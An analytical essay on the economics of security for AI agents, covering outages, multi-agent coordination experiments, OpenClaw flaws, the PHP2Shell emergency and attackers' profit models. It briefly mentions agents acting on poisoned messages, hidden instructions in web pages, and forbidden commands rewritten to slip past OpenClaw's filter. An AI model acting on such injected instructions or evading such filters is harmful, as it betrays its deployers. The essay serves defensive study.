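Pull requests (proposed code changes) have the same problem, and the role of agents is clearer there. Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, describes receiving three in one day for the same issue in Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project. An agent had apparently written each one with little human input. Even if all three had been correct, the project needed only one, and Saucer could have given the task to an agent just as easily. The senders mostly had little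 experience and seemed to want to help.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of pull requests were low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. These figures don't measure harm, because they include AI-written code that is good. The survey also found that AI roughly halves the time people spend writing code and cuts reviewing time by a little over 40%. If contributors used the time they saved to send twice as many changes, total reviewing time would rise by nearly 20%.

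Some projects now refuse outside code altogether. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names Flue and tldraw, whose maintainers prefer to use their own agents. In *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), GitHub, which hosts most such projects, announced an option to turn off pull requests. Refusing outside code protects maintainers' time, but it shuts out careful contributors along with careless ones.

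### Automated traffic

Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that the bandwidth used to download the Wikimedia Foundation's images, videos and other media grew by 50% from January 2024. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributed the growth to crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, in this case to train AI models. These crawlers are not AI agents, so the figure is weak evidence of how much load agents add.

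The number of requests can be a poor measure of *a*. Wikimedia explains in slides from 2025 that people mostly read popular pages, and nearby servers keep copies of those. Bots also visit obscure pages, so their requests more often have to go to the main data centres. Bots account for 65% of the most expensive traffic. An agent that looks up many obscure pages could put the same kind of load on the data centres, and its deployer would reduce that load by storing pages the agent had already fetched.

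Agents probably matter more at GitHub. The site was down for 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. Tsai (2026), in *GitHub Outage*, quotes the company's explanation that demand had exceeded the capacity of critical components. Monthly commits (saved sets of changes) had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* links the growth to AI agents. It reports that GitHub planned in October 2025 for ten times its capacity, but decided by February that it needed to design for thirty times the current scale. Neither account gives the share of commits that agents made, so the link is plausible but unquantified.

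### Near capacity

The GitHub outage is also an example of a threshold. Extra requests do little harm until a system is nearly full, and then they do a great deal. In the model, *g* is almost flat at first and then very steep.

In a simple queueing model, a server can handle an average of 100 requests a second, and requests arrive at random and vary randomly in how long they take to process. The average request then takes 1/(100 − λ) seconds, including waiting time, where λ is the average number arriving each second.

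| Requests a second | Average time (seconds) | With one more request a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 98 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 99 | 1.000 | grows without limit |

At 99 requests a second, if one of 10,000 equal deployers stops sending requests, the average time falls by almost 1%, which is 98 times that deployer's share of the traffic. If the $1,000,000 of harm is proportional to this time, taking full care would remove about $9,800 of harm, compared with $100 before. But the deployer would save only 98 cents of that, so it would still not spend the $5.

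A sharp threshold could in principle give each deployer a stronger self-interested reason to take the precaution. Suppose the $1,000,000 harm occurs in full if fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 deployers take it, and does not occur otherwise. If exactly 999 others have taken it, the next deployer avoids its own $100 loss by spending $5. If nobody else has, spending the $5 prevents no harm. It is hard for a deployer to know how many others have taken the precaution, and buying it is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly 999 have is at least 5%. If each of the others takes it independently with a probability of 10%, the expected number is almost exactly 1,000, but the chance of exactly 999 is only 1.3%.

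GitHub had been running close to its limits. The Stack's *1 month, 5 outages* reports that ordinary events, such as a traffic spike or a routine software deployment, set off five outages in August. In one component of the service that runs automated tests, peak processor use had reached 98% before engineers temporarily lowered it to 80%. In the simple queue above, that change would cut the average time by nine tenths.

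Deployers' traffic was only part of the cause. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes GitHub's finding that a misconfigured rule prevented one component from expanding automatically on 17 August, and the failure then spread to others. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer quoted by Tsai, argues that every system has limits and that a well-designed one rejects the least important requests when it reaches its limits. The shape of *g* therefore depends partly on the platform's design choices. GitHub (2026) wrote in its August availability report that new overload protection for Git, the system that stores the code, had cut the longest delays by 78% while serving 6.4% more traffic.

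Delays depend on the timing of requests as well as their volume. When requests arrive at a steady 80 a second, each takes 0.05 seconds on average in the simple queue. If the rate alternates between 61 and 99, still averaging 80, each request takes one second on average during the busy periods. Agents' requests may be especially likely to bunch together, because many agents run on the same few models and respond to the same information in the same way.

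An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) supports this concern. Agents in groups of nine decided where to send their requests, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received only the shared record. Giving every agent in a group a different number in its prompt raised the average to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. The total number of requests sent to the main option was almost the same in these two conditions, so the improvement came from spreading the requests better among the groups. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but a third model, Haiku, chose the main option every time.

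### One agent for each user

If separate agents get in each other's way, one agent acting for everyone might do better. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using four simulated settings where people's requests competed for a limited resource. Researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or a booking. In each setting, the experimenters compared one coordinator agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one user and could exchange messages.

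The coordinator did better in all four. The table gives average results for two Claude models. Results for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic result is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
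|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Only part of this fits the additive model. In the code queue, teams often failed to put the most valuable changes first, so less important work used up scarce time. With the shared budget, much of the trouble was that agents did too little. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. The shared orders were closer to a weakest-link problem than to a sum, because a single agent could spoil the result by checking out before it had read the others' messages. When Opus 5's failed cases were rerun with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent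 had read those messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule.

Separate agents can also close the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the shared-budget simulation, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Both simulations had a known best outcome, and the experimenters could give every agent the same instructions. Strangers who share a public website have nobody who can instruct all their agents, and they may not want one agent to see all their requests.

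### Heavy users

The 10,000 deployers in the first example were all equally active, but in practice a few may account for most of the activity. Suppose a large firm's agents make 1,000,000 requests a day, and the firm's care removes 90% of the burden. Another 5,000 people take no care, and each person's agents make 10 requests a day in total. The firm adds 100,000 to the sum and the others add 50,000, so the most careful deployer causes two thirds of the harm. Raising the firm's care from 90% to 95% would achieve nothing under weakest link, but here it would reduce the sum by as much as if all 5,000 others became perfectly careful.

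A heavy user that shares in the harm also has more reason to reduce it. By the *s*²*H* formula, a firm that causes and bears 20% of a $1,000,000 harm would save $40,000 by taking full care, while each of the 10,000 equal deployers would save one cent. If the harm falls on volunteer maintainers or a website's owner instead, a firm's size gives it no such incentive, though a large firm is easier to identify and complain to.

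Activity spread over many deployers can also be concentrated in one product. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection from February 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would write over 20% of public commits on GitHub by the end of the year. No single user of Claude Code adds much to that total, but a change to its default settings could affect a large share of those commits at once.

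## Protection that one capable party can supply for everyone

A developer who changes a default setting can make thousands of agents safer at once. So can a researcher who finds a flaw in a popular agent program, a programmer who writes the fix, or an AI company that trains its model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. A second team that produces the same fix a week later adds no protection. These precautions therefore come close to the best-shot case, in which everyone's protection depends on the single greatest effort.

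In the earlier calculation about poisoned messages, an attack kept growing when 6% of the agents that received a message acted on it, but died out at 4%. Thousands of deployers would have to take more care to bring about that reduction themselves. If most of the agents ran on one company's model, that company could bring it about by training the model better.

### Who pays, and why others wait

Suppose a flaw exposes each of 10,000 deployers to an expected loss of $50, and finding and fixing it would cost $20,000. The fix is worth $500,000 to them together, but no single deployer would pay for it. A hosting company that had to compensate 1,000 of them for their losses would save $50,000, so it would pay for the fix, and the other 9,000 deployers would free ride. If there were two such companies, each would prefer that the other pay, so both might wait.

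PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, so many of its users could afford to pay for its security. Yet the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds work on the language, had one full-time employee in October 2026, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). It also pays contractors, who work with volunteers to handle reports of flaws. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asked businesses that depend on PHP to contribute money, a week before two critical flaws became public.

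Some of the money for finding flaws came from elsewhere. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) credits the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, with funding a 2024 audit. A second audit, by the security firm Calif, began in July 2026 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet.

A supplier can also raise money by making some users wait. After WordPress, the most common program for running websites, fixed a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, the security company Wordfence gave its paying customers extra protection the same day. It scheduled the same protection for free users for 16 August (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). In 2006, Anderson and Moore described two firms with a similar business, which bought information about flaws and shared it with subscribers before the public received it. They warned that such a firm could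 make its service more valuable by leaking the information, because the leak would harm everyone who hadn't subscribed.

Developers of agent software could supply more of this protection, but they have little commercial reason to. Anderson and Moore argue that buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software and so won't pay extra for security. A company trying to dominate a new market also tends to put security off. OpenClaw is free, so buyers' unwillingness to pay doesn't explain its early flaws, but its popularity grew faster than its security work. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, note that more than 200,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling reports of flaws.

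### A fix helps only those who install it

Somebody has to write a fix, and then each deployer has to install it. Let *F* be the fraction of the risk that the best available fix removes, and *u* the share of deployers who install it. If the deployers are alike and each one's harm is separate, a fraction 1 − *Fu* of the original harm remains.

If a fix prevents 90% of the harm where it is installed (*F* = 0.9) and 30% of deployers install it (*u* = 0.3), 73% of the harm remains. A perfect fix would lower this only to 70%, while doubling the share of deployers who install the existing one would lower it to 46%. Writing the fix is a best-shot problem, but installing it is closer to a total-effort problem. Installation can also be a weakest-link problem, for example when several firms' agents hold the key to one database and a thief can steal it from any agent that lacks the fix.

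OpenClaw released fixes for three serious flaws on 29 January 2026. One let an attacker take control of an agent by getting its user to click a link, even if the agent's control panel was closed to outsiders. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that most of the installations SecurityScorecard identified soon afterwards were still running older versions.

It isn't clear what "most" refers to. Attackers could remotely control 32% of all the installations SecurityScorecard found, or 55% of the 23,505 with an active control panel. The scan also covered only exposed installations. People who leave a control panel open to the internet may be slower than others to install updates, so uptake among all deployers may have been higher.

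Those who did update soon had to do it again. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of that month, while the developers were still adding fixes for the first group. One update can fix many flaws, so deployers didn't need to update six times a day, but anyone who stopped updating after January would have missed nearly all of these fixes.

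Publishing a fix can also raise the risk for deployers who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose an unfixed installation has a 1% chance of attack each week while the flaw is secret, and a 5% chance once the fix is public. Publishing the fix then reduces weekly harm only if more than 80% of deployers install it.

The first attempts to exploit the WordPress flaw came ninety minutes after the fix in July, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). A deployer who checks for updates once a week installs a fix an average of three and a half days after its release.

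### Protection that arrives by default

WordPress dealt with this problem by forcing affected sites to update automatically. The table compares this with other ways for protection to reach deployers.

| Form of protection | What the deployer must do | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes a fix | Notice it and install it | Anyone who doesn't |
| Developer forces an automatic update | Nothing | Deployers who have blocked updates |
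| Hosting company installs the fix | Nothing | Deployers who manage their own servers |
| Developer sets a safer default | Leave it unchanged | Deployers who change it or keep an old set-up |
| AI company improves a model on its own servers | Nothing | Deployers who use other models |

A safe default protects users only if they keep it, and many users of OpenClaw's control panel may have changed theirs. SecurityScorecard says the panel was open to every network by default, while Censys says it was not. Censys also notes that for remote use, the project's documentation recommended an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that lets a user reach a service open only to the machine it runs on.

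That advice makes sense if the program is local by default and would be less useful if it were already open to everyone, so Censys is probably right, though the evidence is not conclusive. SecurityScorecard observed that people reused the same insecure set-ups, which could explain the disagreement, since a popular installation guide or server template may have changed the setting.

If so, the developers supplied a safe default and tens of thousands of people undid it, directly or by copying someone else's configuration. Many presumably wanted to reach their agent from another device. A remote connection that was both secure and easy to set up might have protected more of them than a stricter default.

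OpenClaw also left other protection to its users. Suwansathit and colleagues find that the program never enforced its sandbox itself, so how well the sandbox confined an agent depended on how each deployer had configured separate software.

When one party protects everyone, its mistakes can reach everyone as quickly as its fixes. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, an online suite for email and documents, began to fail. *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions*, from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, says that users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems within about an hour. Microsoft began to reverse a change to its network configuration, but a day later it had not confirmed that the change was the cause. The failure also cut ChatGPT and Claude off from their users' Microsoft email, calendars and files.

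Suppose 1,000 organisations run their own systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. About ten will fail each year, mostly at different times. If they all move to one provider with the same 1% chance, most years will pass without a failure, but about once a century all 1,000 will fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but a joint failure is harder to cope with because nobody has a working system to lend. But CERIAS thinks most organisations ran their own mail servers worse than Microsoft does, so moving to a central provider may still reduce total harm.

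### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP's 2026 emergency is an unusually well-documented case of protection in two stages, though PHP is not agent software. It involved two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid.

A PHP developer found the first signs of this flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem reported in that year's audit. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so work stalled and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources,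 so more money would have solved only part of the problem.

On 11 August 2026, Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it two weeks later. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes Calif's success partly to AI. The Foundation's developers then made the fix their top priority and eventually worked on it around the clock.

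Anderson and Moore recount Eric Rescorla's argument that removing one flaw from software with many others barely lowers an attacker's chance of finding one, while attackers can learn where to look from every published fix. Frequent fixes are therefore worthwhile only if somebody else would probably have found the same flaws. Andy Ozment later found that such rediscovery was likely for the operating system FreeBSD. Two teams reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, after it had been in the software for more than a decade, which seems to strengthen the case for fixing such flaws promptly. As more people search with similar AI tools, keeping a flaw quiet gives less protection.

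Before releasing the fixes publicly, the Foundation shared them with the largest hosting companies. This made the second stage easier, because a host that installs a fix protects all its customers at once. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell* (the flaws' nickname), quotes the hosting company DreamHost as saying that it had updated its entire network. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that Laravel, which makes tools for PHP programmers, was also preparing fixed versions for its hosting customers.

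Sharing a fix early requires secrecy, though, and secrecy follows the weakest-link rule. If 50 companies know about a flaw and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Including another company protects more customers in advance but makes a leak more likely.

The secret held for more than two months, then leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, leaked screenshots of an attack tool and a public confirmation by the security company watchTowr. PHP released a day early, on 21 October. Daubois adds that the leak was right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, which may have limited its value to attackers.

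The Foundation also accused Chainguard, a software supplier, of breaking the embargo, according to Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. A supplier in this position has a selfish reason to ship early, because its customers get the protection while other sites bear most of the added risk.

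Attacks had begun before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt against one of its decoy servers on 17 October and could not say how the attacker knew about the flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. Much of this activity consisted of attempts, and Wiz saw only a limited number.

Some attacks succeeded. A researcher's decoy servers recorded one by 24 October. The security company Dream then reported that attackers, apparently Chinese and using AI, had taken full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a second flaw. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, puts the number at 24 firewalls in four countries. The mass break-ins many people had feared did not happen, and late in the month SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks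 remain elusive* still reported none.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker credits both the early fixes and the difficulty of the attack. Tsai links to the computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the attack works well against a server with no other visitors but poorly against a busy one, where other people's requests interfere. If Bagley is right, successful attacks on quiet decoy servers reveal little about the danger to busy websites, and many unfixed sites were safe for reasons unrelated to the emergency effort. Nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without the fixes, so the outcome alone can't show how much harm they prevented.

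The second stage was still incomplete at the end of October, when Whittaker wrote that much of the internet remained vulnerable. The emergency release covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, so anyone running an older version faced a larger upgrade. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Deployers who had updated promptly in October therefore had to update again.

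### More fixes than deployers can absorb

Microsoft's monthly release of security fixes covered 974 flaws in September 2026, a record 1,413 in October and 1,093 in November. CERIAS argues that no organisation's own staff can assess a thousand flaws a month, decide which matter most and test the fixes while defending systems that are still unpatched. At ten minutes per flaw, a first look at October's list would take one person about 236 hours, or six working weeks.

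The totals overstate the work for most organisations, which don't use every affected product and can install many fixes in one update. A deployer can also start with the most severe flaws. Microsoft rated 63 of the November flaws critical, and spending ten minutes on each would take less than two days.

Severity ratings for individual flaws may not reflect what an attacker can do by combining them. Suwansathit and colleagues identify three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker take over the machine. A deployer who fixed only critical flaws would still have been vulnerable to this attack.

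Suppliers face a similar limit. Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person still makes each decision and works on each fix. Whittaker relays the Foundation's complaint that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. If AI keeps making flaws easier to find without helping as much with the later steps, money spent on finding more flaws will do less good than money spent on writing and installing fixes.

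### Programmers and testers

Anderson and Moore apply the aggregation rules to the people who make software. A program's correctness can depend on the weakest link, because the most careless programmer may introduce the flaw that lets an attacker in. Testing may depend on total effort, because each tester can find flaws that the others missed. Larger groups do better under total effort and worse under weakest link, so Anderson and Moore advise software companies to hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers.

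Suppose each programmer has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw in a year, and each tester has a 20% chance of catching any given flaw. Going from four programmers to twenty raises the chance of at least one flaw from 19% to 64%. Going from three testers to ten lowers the chance that a given flaw escapes them all from 51% to 11%.

This calculation assumes that extra programmers write extra code. If twenty equally careful programmers share the work that four used to do, each has less opportunity to make a mistake, and the total chance of a flaw stays about the same. The advice to hire programmers who are more competent is therefore better supported than the advice to hire fewer of them.

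OpenClaw's design illustrates the minimum-effort problem. It could receive instructions through 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each platform separately checked whether the sender had permission. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 119 of the 470 advisories to this part of the program. A recurring mistake was to recognise permitted senders by details that a sender could change. An attacker only had to get past the weakest check among the platforms a deployer had connected.

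The developers could instead send every message through a single check written by their best programmers. This would bring the design closer to the best-shot case, although an error in that check would affect all 15 platforms. Skills from outside authors are harder to deal with, because the developers don't choose who writes them.

Additional testers increase the number of known flaws only when they find ones that others missed. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw, which confirmed each other's findings but did not reveal another flaw. AI makes additional testing cheap, but ten teams using similar models may find many of the same flaws and miss the same others.

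Testing also can't make up for a bad design. OpenClaw's filter for dangerous commands tried to identify each command from its text, and researchers kept finding ways to rewrite forbidden commands so that they got through. This part of the program accounted for 77 advisories. Fixing the flaws one at a time blocks only the variants that somebody has already found. One good programmer could block all of them by replacing the filter with a design that doesn't depend on how a command is written.

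## Whether attackers reach the least careful deployers

A careless deployer gives attackers an opportunity, but an attacker still has to exploit it. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why attackers so rarely exploited the carelessness of ordinary internet users. If each person's security were only as good as its weakest link, criminals should have harmed nearly everyone, because nearly everyone was careless about something. In a survey they cite, 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet two estimates from 2007 suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

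Even if all the victims had been among the 90% who reused passwords, more than 94% of those people would have escaped hijacking in any one year. Over ten years, a 5% annual risk that is independent from year to year adds up to a 40% chance of at least one hijacking. Carelessness therefore carried a risk, but a much lower one than the weakest-link rule predicts.

### An attack has to pay on average

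Two billion internet users could not each have had a criminal looking for their weakest point. Florêncio and Herley instead describe criminals who send the same attack to as many people as possible and keep whatever it brings in. Such an attack is profitable only if

(1 − *f*)(*s*₁*g*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ) > *C*(*n*)

where *s*ᵢ is now the chance that the attack works on person *i*, *g*ᵢ is what the criminal would gain from that person, *f* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, and *C*(*n*) is the cost of attacking all *n* people. Each person's care lowers their own *s*, so the criminal's income depends on everyone's care. This makes the defence close to total effort, although extra care by someone who is already immune changes nothing.

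Suppose an attack on 100,000 deployers of AI agents costs $10,000, and each success earns $50. If 0.1% of the deployers are vulnerable, the attack brings in $5,000, so a criminal who expects this won't launch it. The 100 vulnerable deployers escape because the other 99,900 were careful. If 0.5% are vulnerable, the attack brings in $25,000 and all 500 suffer. The attack breaks even at 0.2%, and a small increase in carelessness around that point can expose 200 deployers at once.

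Fraud checks can have a similarly abrupt effect. With 500 vulnerable deployers, if a payment company stopped just over 60% of the thefts, the criminal's income would fall below $10,000. The attack would no longer be worth launching, so the company would in effect prevent all of the thefts. Florêncio and Herley treat such checks as a best-shot defence, because a theft fails if any one check catches it.

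The number of deployers who share a weakness can therefore matter more than how bad the weakness is. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 deployers are careless, and each weakness needs its own attack costing $10,000. If the careless deployers are split evenly among ten different weaknesses, no attack is profitable. If all 1,000 make the same mistake, one attack earns $50,000. This is a disadvantage for AI agents, because thousands of people run the same program and many of them copy the same set-up.

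Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. They suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a criminal can automatically discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. All three hold for one customer in a million, so a criminal must try a million people to get into one account. If that account holds $100 and 100 criminals have the same idea, they earn an average of $1 each.

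The calculation treats the three conditions as independent, which probably makes the attack look too difficult. People who choose weak passwords may also reveal more about themselves online. If the second and third conditions each held for 10% of the customers who met the earlier ones, the attack would work on one customer in 10,000. It would then bring in a hundred times as much, but still only a cent per person tried.

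The profit condition also doesn't directly measure harm, because a criminal's gain can differ from the victim's loss. A hijacked computer may be valuable to a spammer even if its owner loses nothing. The model covers only criminals who want money and don't care whose it is, so it leaves out revenge, espionage and attacks on a particular victim.

### Finding targets worth attacking

In Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, an attack is worthwhile only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. The expected gain is an average over all attempts, including failed ones, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with spam. Other attacks need work on each target, such as a telephone call or a search through the target's social media posts.

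*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) presents Herley's comparison of a targeted attack with a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. A criminal who spends an hour on each target and values that time at the minimum wage of $7.25 can reach 386 people for the same $2,800. That criminal must earn an average of $7.25 per target to break even, whereas the spammer could break even on less than a thousandth of a cent per email.

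Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that a criminal who chooses targets individually can earn even $7.25 an hour only if wealth is both visible and concentrated in a few people. Otherwise the criminal will spend most of those hours on people who aren't worth attacking.

In a later paper, Herley calculates how accurate the criminal's information has to be. A target is viable if the attack would succeed and earn more than it costs. Let *d* be the share of the population that is viable, and *T* the share of attempts that must succeed for the criminal to make a profit. The criminal looks for signs of a viable target, such as a person's occupation or address. By Bayes' theorem, when both shares are small, the signs must be about *T*/*d* times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

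In Herley's example, 1 in 10,000 targets is viable and the criminal needs 1 success in 20 attacks, so *T*/*d* is 500. At that rate, a million deployers would include 100 viable targets. If half of these show the sign, the criminal finds 50 and can tolerate 950 failures, so the sign may appear in at most 950 of the other 999,900 deployers, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. (The sign must therefore be about 526 times as common among viable targets as among the rest, not 500, because Herley's formula is an approximation.) The criminal misses the other 50 viable targets because they don't show the sign.

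A sign that seems reliable can fall far short of this. If it appeared in 90% of viable targets and 10% of the others, the criminal would succeed once in about 1,100 attempts. In the data Herley cites, mammograms, which have had decades of refinement, detect 94% of cancers and give a false alarm for 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5.

An open control panel is one possible sign that an AI agent is a viable target, and anyone can easily find open panels by scanning the internet. If every viable target had an open panel and only 0.2% of other deployers did, exposure alone would give the ratio of 500. If 5% of the others did, the ratio would be only 20, and the criminal would need another way to tell a finance department's agent from a hobby project.

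After breaking in, the criminal still has to make money. In the data Herley cites, hijacked computers sold for only 10 to 18 cents each in developed countries. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices who will accept the money and send it on irreversibly. Cryptocurrency removes some of this difficulty, which may be why the malicious skills on ClawHub searched for digital wallets.

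### Avoiding last place

In the weakest-target game of Grossklags and colleagues, the attacker can see which party or parties are least protected and harms only them. This might fit a criminal who needs only a few machines and takes the easiest ones, or a disgruntled employee who knows where an organisation is vulnerable.

In the first version of the game, no amount of protection can stop the attacker, so protection helps a party only if it has more than somebody else. This version has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which every party makes a single definite choice. If all parties have the same protection below the maximum, each is a target and can escape by adding a tiny amount. If one party is below the rest, the others cut their spending until they are barely above it, and the lowest party then raises its protection past theirs. If all parties are at the maximum, they are all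 still targets, so any of them would do better to stop paying for protection.

Self-insurance doesn't produce a pure equilibrium either. If everyone self-insured and spent nothing on protection, one party could drop its insurance, add a little protection and avoid the attack at almost no cost.

The game does have an equilibrium in which parties choose at random, so nobody knows how much protection will be enough. Suppose an attack would cost an uninsured party an expected 100, full self-insurance costs 40 and full protection costs 50. In equilibrium, every party expects to pay 40 in total, whether it insures itself or relies on some level of protection instead. For these costs, the formulas in Grossklags and colleagues give the following results.

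| Parties | Chance that a party self-insures | Average spending on protection per party | Expected cost to the group | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 10% | 33 | 400 | 40 |
| 100 | 1% | 39 | 4,000 | 40 |

Cost is lowest when one party self-insures and buys no protection, while the others buy just enough to be better protected than it is. A hundred parties acting separately spend about 3,900 on protection that only determines whom the attacker chooses. They overinvest, rather than underinvesting as in the other games, because one party's extra care harms its neighbours by making them more likely to be the target.

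Few parties would volunteer to be the target, but a decoy can take their place. Grossklags and colleagues suggest a honeypot, a computer that its owner sets up to attract attackers and study their methods. If a honeypot cost the group 5, it could replace the self-insured party and reduce the total cost from 40 to about 5. The honeypot works only if attackers can't recognise it and don't go on to other machines. Criminal software that tries every address on the internet will attack the honeypot and then continue to the other machines.

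In a second version of the game, protection can also make the attack fail. If full protection costs no more than self-insurance, the only pure equilibrium is for everyone to protect fully, and the attacker harms nobody. Parties can still overspend. At the earlier prices of 20 for protection and 40 for self-insurance, ten parties would pay 200 in total, although self-insuring a single target would cost only 40.

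The least careful party is the only victim in the weakest-target game, but may escape entirely in Florêncio and Herley's model because criminals there discover who is careless only by attacking. Deployers with exposed agents are probably between these two cases, since a scan reveals an open panel but usually not what the agent behind it can access.

### When the attacker responds

Attackers can also decide how hard to try. In a short final section, Varian makes safety depend on the defender's care minus the attacker's effort. The defender pays *c* per unit of care and gains *v* if the system works. The symbol *d* now stands for the attacker's cost per unit of effort, and the attacker gains *w* if the system fails. If *c*/*v* is lower than *d*/*w*, the attacker gives up and the defender takes just enough care to deter the attacker. If *c*/*v* is higher, the defender must take as much care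 as it can, and the attacker keeps trying.

An attacker who should give up according to this result may still profit from a large effort. Suppose the defender is deployer A from the earlier examples, with a value of 10 and a cost of 1, and the attacker has a gain of 4 and a cost of 1. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.25, so the attacker should give up. A supplies 2.30 units of care, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. A small effort by the attacker would be worth only 0.40 per unit, less than it costs. But 2.30 units of effort would cancel A's care and raise the chance of failure to 100%, which is worth 3.60 to the attacker and leaves a profit of 1.30.

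Varian's conditions compare only small changes in effort. When early precautions do more good than later ones, each further unit of attack does more damage than the one before, so a large attack can be worthwhile even though a small one is not. In this example, the attacker gives up only if it cannot mount an attack of more than about 1.6 units. Varian's result therefore describes attackers with limited resources better than it describes governments.

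Comparing the ratios still helps show what cheaper AI might do. If it halves both sides' costs, the defender keeps its advantage. If it cuts the attacker's cost by two thirds and leaves the defender's unchanged, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.08 and the attacker gains the advantage.

### What AI changes

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models could make attacks on little-used software profitable. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. Much of that cost is the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular programs, even though obscure ones are easier to break into.

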